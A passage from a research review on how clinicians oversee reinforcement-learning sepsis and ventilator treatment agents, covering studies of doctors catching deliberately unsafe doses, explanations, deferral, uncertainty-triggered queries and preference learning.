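Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76). In about seven more cases they would have let the dose go ahead but asked for a senior opinion, and in about six they did neither. The paper's abstract gives the rejection rate as 92% because it counts the requests for help as rejections. A senior colleague would probably have caught most of those seven doses, but doctors with at least five years' experience in intensive care let 17% of the unsafe doses through themselves. Junior doctors stopped a similar share (79%) and asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the experienced doctors.

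The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the doctors' own first choices varied widely even though they had the same information. When a doctor stops a safe dose, the patient usually gets ordinary care, so this does little direct harm, but the patient loses any benefit of the agent's advice.

At these two rates, doctors on a ward where unsafe advice is rare would mostly stop safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, then among 10,000 recommendations doctors would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of their interventions would concern a dangerous dose. Developers who retrained the agent on these interventions would mostly be teaching it to agree with usual practice.

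Stopping a dose is also not the same as being unaffected by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far the advice moved each doctor's own prescription:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence score of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. Scores for safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. When a recommendation is extreme, however, even a low score can mean a large change in dose. A doctor who first chose 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline, saw a recommendation of 0.75 and settled on 0.18 has a score of only 0.12, but has raised the dose by 80%. On average, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which reduces the danger if a colleague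 is available.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then argued with the doctor's decision. The nurse told doctors who had stopped the dose that the AI had seen thousands more patients than the staff had, that new technology was pointless if nobody used it, and that the family might complain if staff overruled the AI. Doctors who had allowed the dose heard arguments for stopping it. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their minds, both of them junior, and both switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it. The numbers are too small to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital, and a scripted nurse may be less convincing than a trusted colleague.

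### Where doctors looked, and what explanations did

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard. If the reason for a recommendation makes no sense for the patient in the bed, the doctor should notice and reject it. The screen in the simulation showed four kinds at once:

- a description in words of how much higher the Q-value of the recommended dose was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change of dose
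- the five measurements that had contributed most to the recommendation
- the three training examples that had influenced it most

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The other 19 had no usable recordings, mainly because the glasses could not track their pupils reliably. The doctors with usable recordings fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, and almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Although the doctors had noticed that something was odd, they did not look significantly more at the patient's chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice.

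The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each kind of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

The experiment does not rule out that explanations can help. Nineteen doctors were too few to detect a modest effect. More importantly, Nagendran and colleagues showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe dose for each patient, so doctors could not use them to tell the two apart. The experiment did test whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, and it found no clear sign that they do.

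Other studies also give little reason to rely on explanations. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past cases with three AI tools, which combined recommendations and explanations in different ways. With every tool, they did better when the AI was most accurate and worse when it was misleading. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment with people outside medicine, in which adding an explanation, good or bad, made advice more influential.

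### Ignoring, negotiating and second-guessing

Clinicians do more with recommendations than accept or stop them. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records from the same Boston source and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians over video calls. Each clinician talked through four real cases, one without AI and three with progressively more information. The researchers chose moments when the agent disagreed with what most doctors had done.

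Seven clinicians ignored the agent throughout. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how unsure they were, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. The other twelve adapted its recommendations by taking the fluid and leaving the vasopressor, changing the amount, or agreeing with a drug but postponing it for a couple of hours to see whether fluid worked first. Explanations made clinicians rate the agent as more useful and feel more confident, but did not change how often they agreed with it. They agreed about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for clinicians who had not seen the advice.

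The patient can therefore receive a treatment that neither the agent nor a typical unaided doctor would have chosen. In 36 of the 72 decisions made with AI, the clinician chose differently from most senior doctors working unaided, and only six of those 36 decisions fully matched the agent's advice. Off-policy estimates for the agent alone do not measure the results of decisions that combine its advice with the clinician's judgment.

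Some objections were well founded. Eleven clinicians wanted to collect information the agent lacked, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responded. Several were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours, the agent's fixed time step, because they normally check the effect of a fluid dose within an hour or two. Other objections would also lead clinicians to reject useful new advice. Eight expected the agent to follow the guidelines, which call for fluids first, and some rejected early vasopressors for that reason, although some evidence supports giving them early.

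Three years later, some of the same researchers tested other kinds of help in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026). They followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. The software, which did not use RL, found the 100 most similar past patients and turned their records into eight kinds of cue, such as the patient's unusual features, the risk under a chosen plan, how many doctors had taken an action, or a recommended plan.

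Seeing an option on the screen made fellows much more likely to consider it. For one patient with too much fluid in his body, 12 of the 19 fellows who saw diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) on the screen considered giving them, and nine did so. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. Fellows also dropped plans after learning that few other doctors had chosen them. They rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after something on the screen had led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition.

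One cue, which flagged a woman's history of heart-valve disease as a reason to be careful with fluid, did lead doctors to check the data again. Four of the five fellows who saw it looked for further evidence, concluded that the disease had resolved, and decided she could tolerate more fluid. A prompt to check a particular fact may support oversight better than a recommended dose with four reasons, though only five fellows saw this cue. The study also did not measure whether any of the cues led to better decisions. A wrong cue might influence doctors just as much, and if it only mentions an option, they have no explicit recommendation to reject.

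### From six cases to months on a ward

Doctors in the simulation stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but they would probably stop fewer on a real ward. They knew that researchers were watching. A third of the advice was unsafe, so a doctor who had seen one absurd dose had reason to suspect the next. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. Every doctor had chosen a dose before seeing the advice, whereas a busy doctor might look at the advice first.

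Subtler errors can produce much worse results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The figures do not apply directly to choosing a dose, which is a different task from reading a scan, but ten correct suggestions were enough to establish the system's credibility, and a bedside agent might give hundreds before its first serious mistake.

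Not all clinicians over-rely on AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. A hospital could have some staff who follow bad advice and others who ignore good advice.

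Months of use may not correct these habits, because doctors can have trouble learning where a system fails. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this kind of learning in two experiments. An AI wrongly labelled fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results, which showed that all of them were equally sensitive. The physicians struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. Learning this should be even harder in sepsis, where outcomes come later and depend on much besides the dose.

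A real ward also has safeguards that the simulation lacked. Doctors can watch a patient's blood pressure respond and correct a dose within the hour. They usually set a target and leave the nurse to adjust the drug, so the nurse might also notice an absurd dose. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a similar case in Nevada, involving a sepsis alert rather than a treatment agent. The alert prompted a senior nurse to order fluids for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Another nurse, Adam Hart, saw her dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys could not clear the fluid and it might end up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug instead, so oversight depended on Hart's refusal and on a doctor happening to be nearby.

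### What time pressure does

The doctors in the simulation had no time limit and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. At that pace, a doctor responsible for 20 patients would need 108 minutes to review one recommendation for each. If new recommendations came every four hours, the reviews would take almost 11 hours a day. Doctors who already know their patients would be faster, but they would also have other work to do.

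The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists time pressure among the conditions that make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice or check it too little. But when a decision is urgent because of the patient's condition, clinicians may be less willing to accept advice. In the 2023 study, clinicians who negotiated were more willing to accept advice they disagreed with for stable patients than for those who seemed to be getting worse. An agent could therefore have the least influence on the treatment of the sickest patients, even if its advice for them was good.

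### Whether a doctor is a sufficient safety check

The case for relying on doctors is that they stopped most of the dangerous doses without any training on the system's weaknesses, and asked for help more often after unsafe advice (57% of cases) than after safe advice (36%). They can also use information that no database contains. Better preparation might help them stop a larger share of dangerous doses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess the patient before seeing the advice and practise on deliberately wrong recommendations.

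However, doctors who had time to think still missed about one unsafe dose in six, even though these doses were chosen to be obviously wrong. Suppose an agent makes a recommendation for each of 20 patients every four hours, and one recommendation in 100 is unsafe. If doctors miss 17% of those, an unsafe dose gets through about every five days. That rate would be unacceptable for errors as large as those in the simulation.

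Fixed rules like those Zhao recommends could block many of the largest errors before a doctor sees them. A rule against starting noradrenaline at 0.75 micrograms would have protected the 84-year-old woman even if nobody had noticed the dose. But no simple limit on fluid would have protected the woman with leaking heart valves, because her unsafe rate of 278 ml an hour was less than a third of the safe rate for the man with pneumonia. Stopping that dose requires someone to read about her valves and understand what the fluid would do, which is the kind of check a rushed doctor is most likely to skip.

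## Offering several good treatments or handing the decision back to the doctor

The doctors in the simulated ward had to judge one recommendation for every patient. On a real ward, this would take up much of a doctor's day. Developers can instead design an agent to show several treatments that it rates about equally, hand over decisions that a doctor would probably make better, or request a doctor's input only when its estimates conflict.

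### Showing every treatment that is nearly as good as the best

An agent rewarded only for survival rates two treatments equally if they save equally many patients, even if one is gentler. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, therefore trained an agent to show every treatment whose value is close to the best. The doctor can then choose according to side effects, the patient's wishes or the equipment available. In a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, half of the clinicians adapted an agent's recommendations. A set of options would show such clinicians which changes the agent rates almost as highly as its top recommendation.

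A set-valued policy assigns each state at least one action, and often several. Its tolerance, ζ, is the largest share of the best achievable value that can be lost through the doctor's choices. Suppose four treatments have Q-values of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.60, and the tolerance is 5%. The threshold is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the agent shows the first three. Tang and colleagues chose a percentage because a fixed margin would matter more for a very sick patient, whose best Q-value might be 0.30. A loss of 0.045 would be 15% of that value, compared with 5% of 0.90.

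In this simple version, small losses can add up over the course of treatment. An ordinary Q-value assumes that the patient will receive the best treatment at every later step, but the doctor may pick a slightly worse option each time. If each choice preserves 95% of the best remaining value, ten choices in a row preserve 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Tang and colleagues show that if each choice can fall short of the best value by up to a fixed margin ε, the total loss can reach ε ÷ (1 − γ), or 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

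They limit the loss by applying the tolerance to the whole remaining course of treatment. The value of a set is the value of the worst action in it, on the assumption that the doctor will also make the worst permitted choice at every later step:

V(s) = lowest Q(s, a) among the actions shown in state s

Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ × expected V of the next state

The agent shows an action only if this worst-case Q-value is at least (1 − ζ) times the best achievable value. In the example, poor but permitted later choices might reduce the third treatment's value from 0.86 to 0.84. That is below the 0.855 threshold, so the agent would no longer show it.

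To learn these values, the program first estimates the best achievable value of each state with ordinary Q-learning. It then goes through the recorded stays again, and at each step finds which actions in the next state currently pass the threshold. It moves the Q-value of the recorded action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the lowest-valued action that passes. If none pass, it uses the value of the highest-valued action instead.

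Tang and colleagues proved that this procedure finds a unique solution that respects the tolerance, provided that rewards are never negative and a patient never returns to an earlier state. Loops can break the guarantee. Suppose that waiting four hours before treatment does little harm if it happens once, so the agent adds waiting to the set. A set that always permits waiting lets the doctor wait forever, so the worst-case value of waiting drops and the agent removes it. A single wait then looks harmless again, so the agent adds it back, and the cycle repeats without end. Developers can prevent loops by making time part of the state, but this leaves fewer examples for each state.

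In a simulated grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water, the method found several routes and stayed within the tolerance. Choosing actions by ordinary Q-values exceeded the tolerance even when it was set below 4%. In simulations where the agent could return to earlier states, the sets sometimes failed to converge, mainly when the tolerance was large or the discount factor was close to 1.

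Tang and colleagues then used the records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with 750 states and 25 dose combinations as in the AI Clinician. Neither condition of the proof holds for this data, because patients can return to earlier states and death earned −100. With a tolerance of 5%, half of the states had more than one recommended action. Two off-policy methods estimated that the set-valued policy's value was 8% and 3% lower than the single best policy's, which roughly fits the tolerance. However, these estimates spread 99% of the probability across the recommended actions, so they do not test what happens when a doctor keeps choosing the worst one.

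A critical-care physician on the team helped interpret the sets. Many sets grouped similar fluid volumes, which seemed reasonable for some patients. But the agent also rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as equivalent to no treatment. The team suggests that patients who receive such doses are so ill that either choice leads to a similar outcome. Another possible explanation is that the data included almost no such patients who went untreated, the same gap that misled the agents in Gottesman and colleagues' study. The agent also offered fewer options for sicker patients, so doctors would have the most choice when treating healthier patients, for whom it probably matters least.

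Two treatments can have similar estimated values even when the estimates are poor. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for single decisions. One of its methods calculates a confidence interval for each treatment's expected outcome and removes a treatment only if its upper limit is below the highest lower limit of any treatment. If the best treatment's interval runs from 0.85 to 0.95, a rarely used treatment with an estimate of 0.60 and an interval from 0.30 to 0.90 stays in the set, although a 5% tolerance would exclude it. A doctor therefore needs to know whether the treatments in a set are about equally good or just can't be ranked from the data.

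Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also point out that the value of a set of treatments depends on how doctors choose from it. They estimate this value assuming either that doctors choose at random or that doctors keep their past preferences among the options shown. In data on 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilisation, another of their methods gave most patients more than one acceptable hormone dose. A doctor could then pick the lowest to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries.

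An experiment suggests that letting people choose from a narrowed set of options can work better than leaving the decision entirely to them or to an AI agent. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 members of the public play a game about putting out a spreading wildfire. An agent trained with RL removed the options it rated poorly. At the best setting, participants scored about 30% better than people who played alone and 2.3% better than the agent. The team found that setting by testing many set sizes on people, whereas a tolerance fixed in advance may give doctors too much choice or too little. Participants could not choose anything outside the set, which would be dangerous in a hospital if the set left out the right treatment.

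### Handing over before the harm is done

A doctor who chooses from a set of treatments takes part in every decision, whereas with deferral the agent makes some decisions and leaves others to the doctor. Earlier deferral methods evaluated each decision separately, by its immediate result. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) extended deferral to decisions that affect one another.

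They consider a hospital that receives a finished policy from elsewhere and may not be allowed to change it. The hospital's own records show how its patients respond and how its doctors treat them. At each step, the program compares two courses of action. In one, the agent acts now and may hand over later. In the other, the doctor acts now, and the agent may take over again afterwards. The agent defers if

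P(value if the agent acts now < value if the doctor acts now − c) > τ

where c is the cost of using the doctor's time and τ is a threshold the hospital sets. To find the probability, the program draws many plausible models of how patients change from the records and counts how often the doctor comes out ahead.

Suppose an agent is about to give more fluid to a patient whose lungs are beginning to fill, and c, the penalty for handing over, is 0.05. If the doctor takes over now, the patient's chance of survival is 0.80. If the agent gives the fluid and the doctor can remove it at the next step, the chance is 0.78. Handing over now would gain only 0.02, which is less than c, so the agent continues. If the damage would be lasting and the chance of survival would fall to 0.65, handing over would gain 0.15, so the agent should do it at once. The choice depends on whether the doctor could still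 repair the consequences later, even if the agent's prediction that the fluid will raise blood pressure over the next few hours is quite certain.

The program therefore has to predict the doctor's later decisions as well as the agent's. It works backwards from the last step, so at each step it has already worked out in which later states the agent would hand the decision to the doctor. For those states it uses the treatment that doctors gave in the records, and for the others it uses the agent's policy.

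Joshi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight states, one of which subtracted 5 points while each of the others added 1. The agent made bad choices in three states that looked harmless but came before the penalized one. Their method handed over the decision in those three states. A version that considered only immediate rewards waited until the patient had reached the penalized state, when it was too late. The table compares total rewards in all four tests. The scales differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

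| Test | Agent alone | "Doctor" alone | With deferral | Decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state simulation | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Simulated type 1 diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, switch to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, different virus subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination beat the doctor's policy in every test, although the error ranges overlap for second-line HIV drugs. But no real doctor took over any decision. In the diabetes test, the "doctor" was another RL agent that occasionally acted at random. In the HIV tests, when the program handed over a decision, the treatment came from guidelines or clinical collaborators. The method assumes that a doctor who takes over will act as the records predict. A doctor called to a patient whom the agent has managed for hours may know less about that patient than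 the doctors in the records did, and may make worse decisions.

Deferral does not change the agent's treatment policy, so the agent will hand over similar cases in future. To help the doctor who takes over, the agent can also report the sources of its uncertainty. In one diabetes example, only 1% of the uncertainty came from the agent's limited knowledge of how patients respond. The rest came from the unpredictability of the patient's condition, which more data would not reduce.

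An agent can also leave decisions to the doctor by default. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for antibiotic prescriptions, which it treats as single decisions. When the agent defers, it receives the reward earned by the doctor's choice plus a bonus, λ. The agent therefore learns to step in mainly when the doctor is likely to prescribe an ineffective drug, and a larger bonus makes it step in less often. The aim is to reduce alert fatigue, in which doctors start to ignore computer warnings because they receive too many.

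### Asking when five networks disagree

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, describe an agent that would ask for help and learn from the answers. It learns a first policy from past records, then continues to update it during use. Five separately trained neural networks each estimate the Q-value of every treatment, and the agent recommends the treatment with the highest average. For each treatment it also calculates

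disagreement = standard deviation of the five Q-values ÷ size of their mean

The agent takes the largest disagreement over all treatments, compresses it to a number between 0 and 1 with tanh, and queries an expert if the result is above 0.2. It therefore asks when the standard deviation of the networks' estimates for any treatment is more than about 20% of their mean. If the estimates for the treatment with the most disagreement are 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the disagreement is 0.09 and the agent does not ask. If they are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, the disagreement is 0.35 and the agent asks.

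The measure can send a doctor unnecessary queries. It uses the largest disagreement, so the networks can trigger a query by disagreeing about a treatment that none of them would recommend. Dividing by the mean also exaggerates small differences when the mean is near zero. Estimates with a mean and standard deviation of 0.01 have a disagreement of 1, five times the level that triggers a query. The measure can also miss serious errors, because five networks trained on the same biased records may agree on a wrong treatment.

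Before a treatment takes effect, a separate safety gate uses fixed rules to check whether blood pressure, heart rate, glucose, oxygen and temperature are within set ranges and whether the patient has a condition that rules the drug out. If oxygen is very low, the agent must choose a conservative treatment and query an expert, however closely the networks agree. The rules don't rank the permitted treatments. In the simulation, conservative Q-learning received less than half the reward of the new system, yet both passed the gate 99.9% of the time.

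The program is designed to learn from clinicians, who answer each query by entering a treatment and an expected outcome. It updates its networks after every 20 new answers. In the experiments, however, a model that predicts treatment outcomes answered the queries instead of clinicians. In the 2025 study, the same model also helped to score the policies. The tests therefore show that the software can run the loop from query to update, but not that doctors' answers would improve treatment.

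The simulated patients had ten measurements each, and partway through the test they became about 20 years older. The agent queried the outcome model at 13.1% of steps, compared with 13.7% to 20.8% for the alternatives. It took about a thousandth of a second per step, which does not measure how long a doctor would take. It also collected the most answers, 1,620 compared with 800 for conservative Q-learning. But given their query rates, it must have processed about 12,400 steps and conservative Q-learning only 3,800, so collecting more answers does not show that it learned more efficiently.

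*Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) added records of 587 ovarian cancer patients. The query rate rose to 39.9%, probably because few treatments had left patients free of tumours, so the networks had few successes to learn from. The new policy earned a simulated reward of 33.3, compared with 14.1 for the best alternative. Patients in the records had only about four treatment events each, and becoming tumour-free earned 1 point, so a reward of 33 can only come from simulated courses much longer than the real ones. The safety rules for these patients mainly checked age, general fitness and whether the recorded cancer stage was valid, so perfect compliance with them is weak evidence that the policy chose drugs well.

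Specialists in gynaecological cancer reviewed the finished system's reports and found the recommendations generally plausible, but their opinions were not used to retrain it. In five example cases, the agent recommended the treatment class that the patient had received, although two of those patients still had tumours afterwards.

### The cost of a question, and of no answer

The table applies the rates from these studies to the earlier example of a doctor with 20 patients and new recommendations every four hours, again at 5.4 minutes per decision. The rates come from very different tests, so the results are only rough illustrations.

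| Design | Decisions for the doctor per day | Time needed | Effect of no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several treatments to choose from | 120 | 10.8 hours | No choice among the options, unless the system has a default |
| Deferral of 40% of decisions | 48 | 4.3 hours | Nobody makes a decision that the agent should not make |
| Queries at 13% of steps | 16 | 1.4 hours | The patient gets no expert opinion, and the agent gets no training example |

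Deferral and queries save this time only if the agent treats the other patients without a doctor's approval. If a doctor must still approve every dose, as in the planned XP2 study, a query only marks the cases that need a closer look. This could help a busy doctor, but it might also make the doctor less careful with unmarked cases, including those where all five networks are wrong.

Offering several treatments loses the least benefit when no doctor responds, because the system could default to the option with the highest value. The patient would miss only what the doctor knew and the agent did not. With deferral, the same default would be harmful, because the agent hands over the decisions where it expects to choose worse than the doctor. A hospital would need another fallback, such as continuing the current treatment or calling a second doctor. Handing over early would leave more time to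 respond before the patient deteriorates.

Queries can also arrive in clusters. If an agent updates its advice for 20 patients at once and defers eight cases, a doctor who needs 5.4 minutes for each will finish the last one after 43 minutes. Joshi and colleagues use a constant penalty c for each deferral and suggest a lower one in critical care than for chronic illness, because mistakes are more dangerous there. This would send more cases to doctors who have very little time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that can pass cases to human experts, instead bases the penalty on how many cases are already waiting. An agent that did this would decide more borderline cases itself when the doctor was busy and save the doctor's time for the most serious ones.

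The delay in the disagreement-based system is partly deliberate. Qin and colleagues wait until they have enough uncertain cases for a batch, then select a varied group for the expert. This makes good use of the expert's time for training, but an answer may come too late for the patient whose case raised the question. That may be acceptable in ovarian cancer, where doctors can take days to choose a treatment, but not for a patient in shock. Missing answers can also distort what the agent learns. If doctors reply mainly on quiet shifts, the agent will learn least from the busiest ones, when patients may be sicker and help is hardest to get.

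## Learning clinicians' preferences from ventilator choices, notes and overrides

Qin and colleagues' agent learns from clinicians only when they stop to answer a question. Hospital records already contain many clinical judgements that take no extra time to collect, such as the ventilator settings doctors choose, the discharge summaries they write, and the computer recommendations they override. Developers can treat each of these as a comparison that ranks one treatment or result above another, and learn a reward from thousands of them.

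### How comparisons become a reward

Doctors can often tell which of two treatments is better without being able to put a number on either. The Bradley-Terry model derives the numbers from the comparisons. It gives each option a reward, r, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that clinicians will prefer each half the time. If A's reward is 1.1 higher, it predicts that they will prefer A 75% of the time. A gap of 2.2 raises this to 90%. A program learns the rewards by finding the values that make the clinicians' answers most likely. If clinicians prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(75 ÷ 25), or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, the model places A 2.2 above C and predicts that they would prefer A to C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. If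 they prefer A to B in all 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so programs usually add a penalty that keeps rewards small.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. A high learned reward therefore shows only that clinicians preferred an option to the alternatives they saw, all of which may have been bad.

The same formula works for whole courses of treatment. The program adds up the rewards at each step to get the total for a course, then adjusts the step rewards until the courses people preferred have the higher totals. An RL agent can then train on the step rewards.

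### Ranking sepsis stays from discharge summaries

The AI Clinician received a single signal, survival or death, for a stay of about 14 decisions. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, looked for a richer one in discharge summaries, where doctors describe how a patient responded and recovered. A language model read the summaries of intensive-care patients in Boston and gave each stay a score:

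| Score | Course of the stay |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe unresolved complications, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The team then paired stays with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. The ranking came from the language model, which followed the researchers' written instructions. The doctors who wrote the summaries described one patient at a time and did not rank them. Three clinicians checked 150 summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. Almost all disagreements were by one point.

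The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Clinicians found this harder to judge, and any two of them gave the same rating only about half the time. In training, each pair counts in proportion to

weight = difference in scores × relevance of stay 1 × relevance of stay 2

A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2.16, while a pair with scores of 5 and 4 and relevance of 0.5 each has a weight of 0.25. The program also requires a larger gap in reward when the scores are further apart.

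Tan and colleagues trained several agents on 25,370 stays with the same algorithm but different rewards. They measured how far each patient's actual doses were from each agent's recommendations, adjusting for age, severity and other recorded factors. For the agent trained on notes, each standard deviation of extra distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support in the first week and 7.8 more hours of shock. For the agent trained on survival, the figures were 0.62 days and 5.1 hours. The two agents did about equally well on mortality. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

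The paper presents these results as associations, and the outcome definitions are another reason for caution. A day counts as free of organ support only if the patient receives no vasopressor, and shock counts as present whenever a vasopressor is running. The agent trained on notes recommended little treatment for less severely ill patients. When doctors also gave these patients little treatment, their decisions closely matched the agent's recommendations, and the patients had more support-free days partly by definition.

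A comparison with random advice also suggests that distance from a policy can reflect how ill patients were, even after the adjustment. Patients did better the further their doses were from those of a policy that picked doses at random, with 0.21 more support-free days and shock that ended about four hours sooner. Doses picked at random are moderate on average, and doctors mostly gave low ones, so the patients furthest from the random policy were probably those who needed little treatment.

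The same problem can distort the reward. Each comparison is between two patients who may have differed in severity as well as treatment. If the sicker one received more vasopressor and did worse for reasons the data don't record, the program learns to penalise vasopressors. Timing also introduces error, because the summaries cover the whole hospital stay but the treatment data cover at most 72 hours around the diagnosis. A complication in the second week therefore lowers the reward for doses given in the first three days.

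### Learning one clinician's ventilator style

Ventilator settings are a more direct record of what clinicians prefer. Staff choose the oxygen concentration, the breathing rate, the size or pressure of each breath, and the PEEP, the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs after each breath out. Two competent doctors may pursue the same goal differently, one in small steps and the other with a single large change. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ventilator Decision Support System (VDSS), which is designed to adapt to such differences.

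VDSS divides each adjustment among several modules, most of them language models with one task each:

1. One module interprets the ventilator's pressure and flow curves, and another combines them with the patient's measurements to list abnormalities.
2. The next modules identify the phase of treatment and its goals, then decide whether to change any setting at all.
3. If a change is needed, further modules choose what to fix first, whether to switch the ventilator mode, and which settings to change.
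4. Fixed program code checks the proposal against safety limits and the ventilator's own constraints.
5. The clinician accepts or rejects the proposal.

A clinician who rejects a proposal gives the reason and the settings at issue. Another module turns this into constraints and reruns only the part of the process that the objection affects. In the paper's example, the curves suggested that air might be getting trapped in a patient's lungs. The clinician rejected the first proposal because it was not feasible locally, and accepted the second.

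Replanning by itself is decision oversight, because it changes only the current recommendation. The system learns after the clinician accepts a proposal, using a contextual bandit, a simple form of RL in which the agent picks one of several options based on the current situation, observes the result, and updates its estimate of that option. Unlike Q-learning, a contextual bandit does not account for how a choice affects later situations.

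The bandit in VDSS chooses among 12 preferences, including small cautious steps, decisive changes, lung protection, comfort, weaning from the ventilator, and waiting when information is insufficient. After each accepted proposal, a language model summarises what the exchange revealed about the clinician, and the bandit updates that clinician's profile. For example, if a clinician rejects a cut in PEEP from 12 to 8 and then accepts a cut to 10, the profile shifts towards cautious steps and the system favours smaller changes the next time. This learning feedback affects only how the system ranks proposals. The safety limits stay fixed, so no clinician can loosen them by repeatedly accepting risky settings.

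Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,309 past records with 7,447 ventilator settings. When it had to predict the next setting that staff had recorded, VDSS explained 74% of the variance, compared with 15% for the same language model without the modules. Clinicians then reviewed 100 adjustment cycles and rated the proposals from 1 to 5:

| Version | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 2.75 |
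| VDSS without preferences or ventilator curves | 3.50 |
| VDSS without preferences | 3.81 |
| Full VDSS | 4.09 |

The learned preferences therefore account for 0.28 of the 1.34-point improvement, and the division into modules accounts for more than half. The number of rejections before each acceptance also trended downward over 100 cycles, but these cycles came from a single clinician, who may have grown used to the system while it was adapting.

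Neither test measures benefit to patients. A system can predict recorded settings well by copying doctors' mistakes, and clinicians may give high ratings to proposals that resemble their own habits. The system is also slow, averaging 305 seconds per cycle with small language models on a desktop graphics card. A five-minute wait may be acceptable for a routine adjustment, but not when a patient's oxygen level suddenly drops.

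Li and colleagues decided against conventional RL for the ventilator settings because their data covered 13 ventilation modes, each with its own settings, and most modes had few examples.

### Why agreement with VentPilot is not yet a benefit

VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, uses offline RL to recommend ventilator settings. In the Nonalgorithmic commentary *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the researcher Azra Bihorac reports that the system also incorporates intensivists' preferences, but does not describe how.

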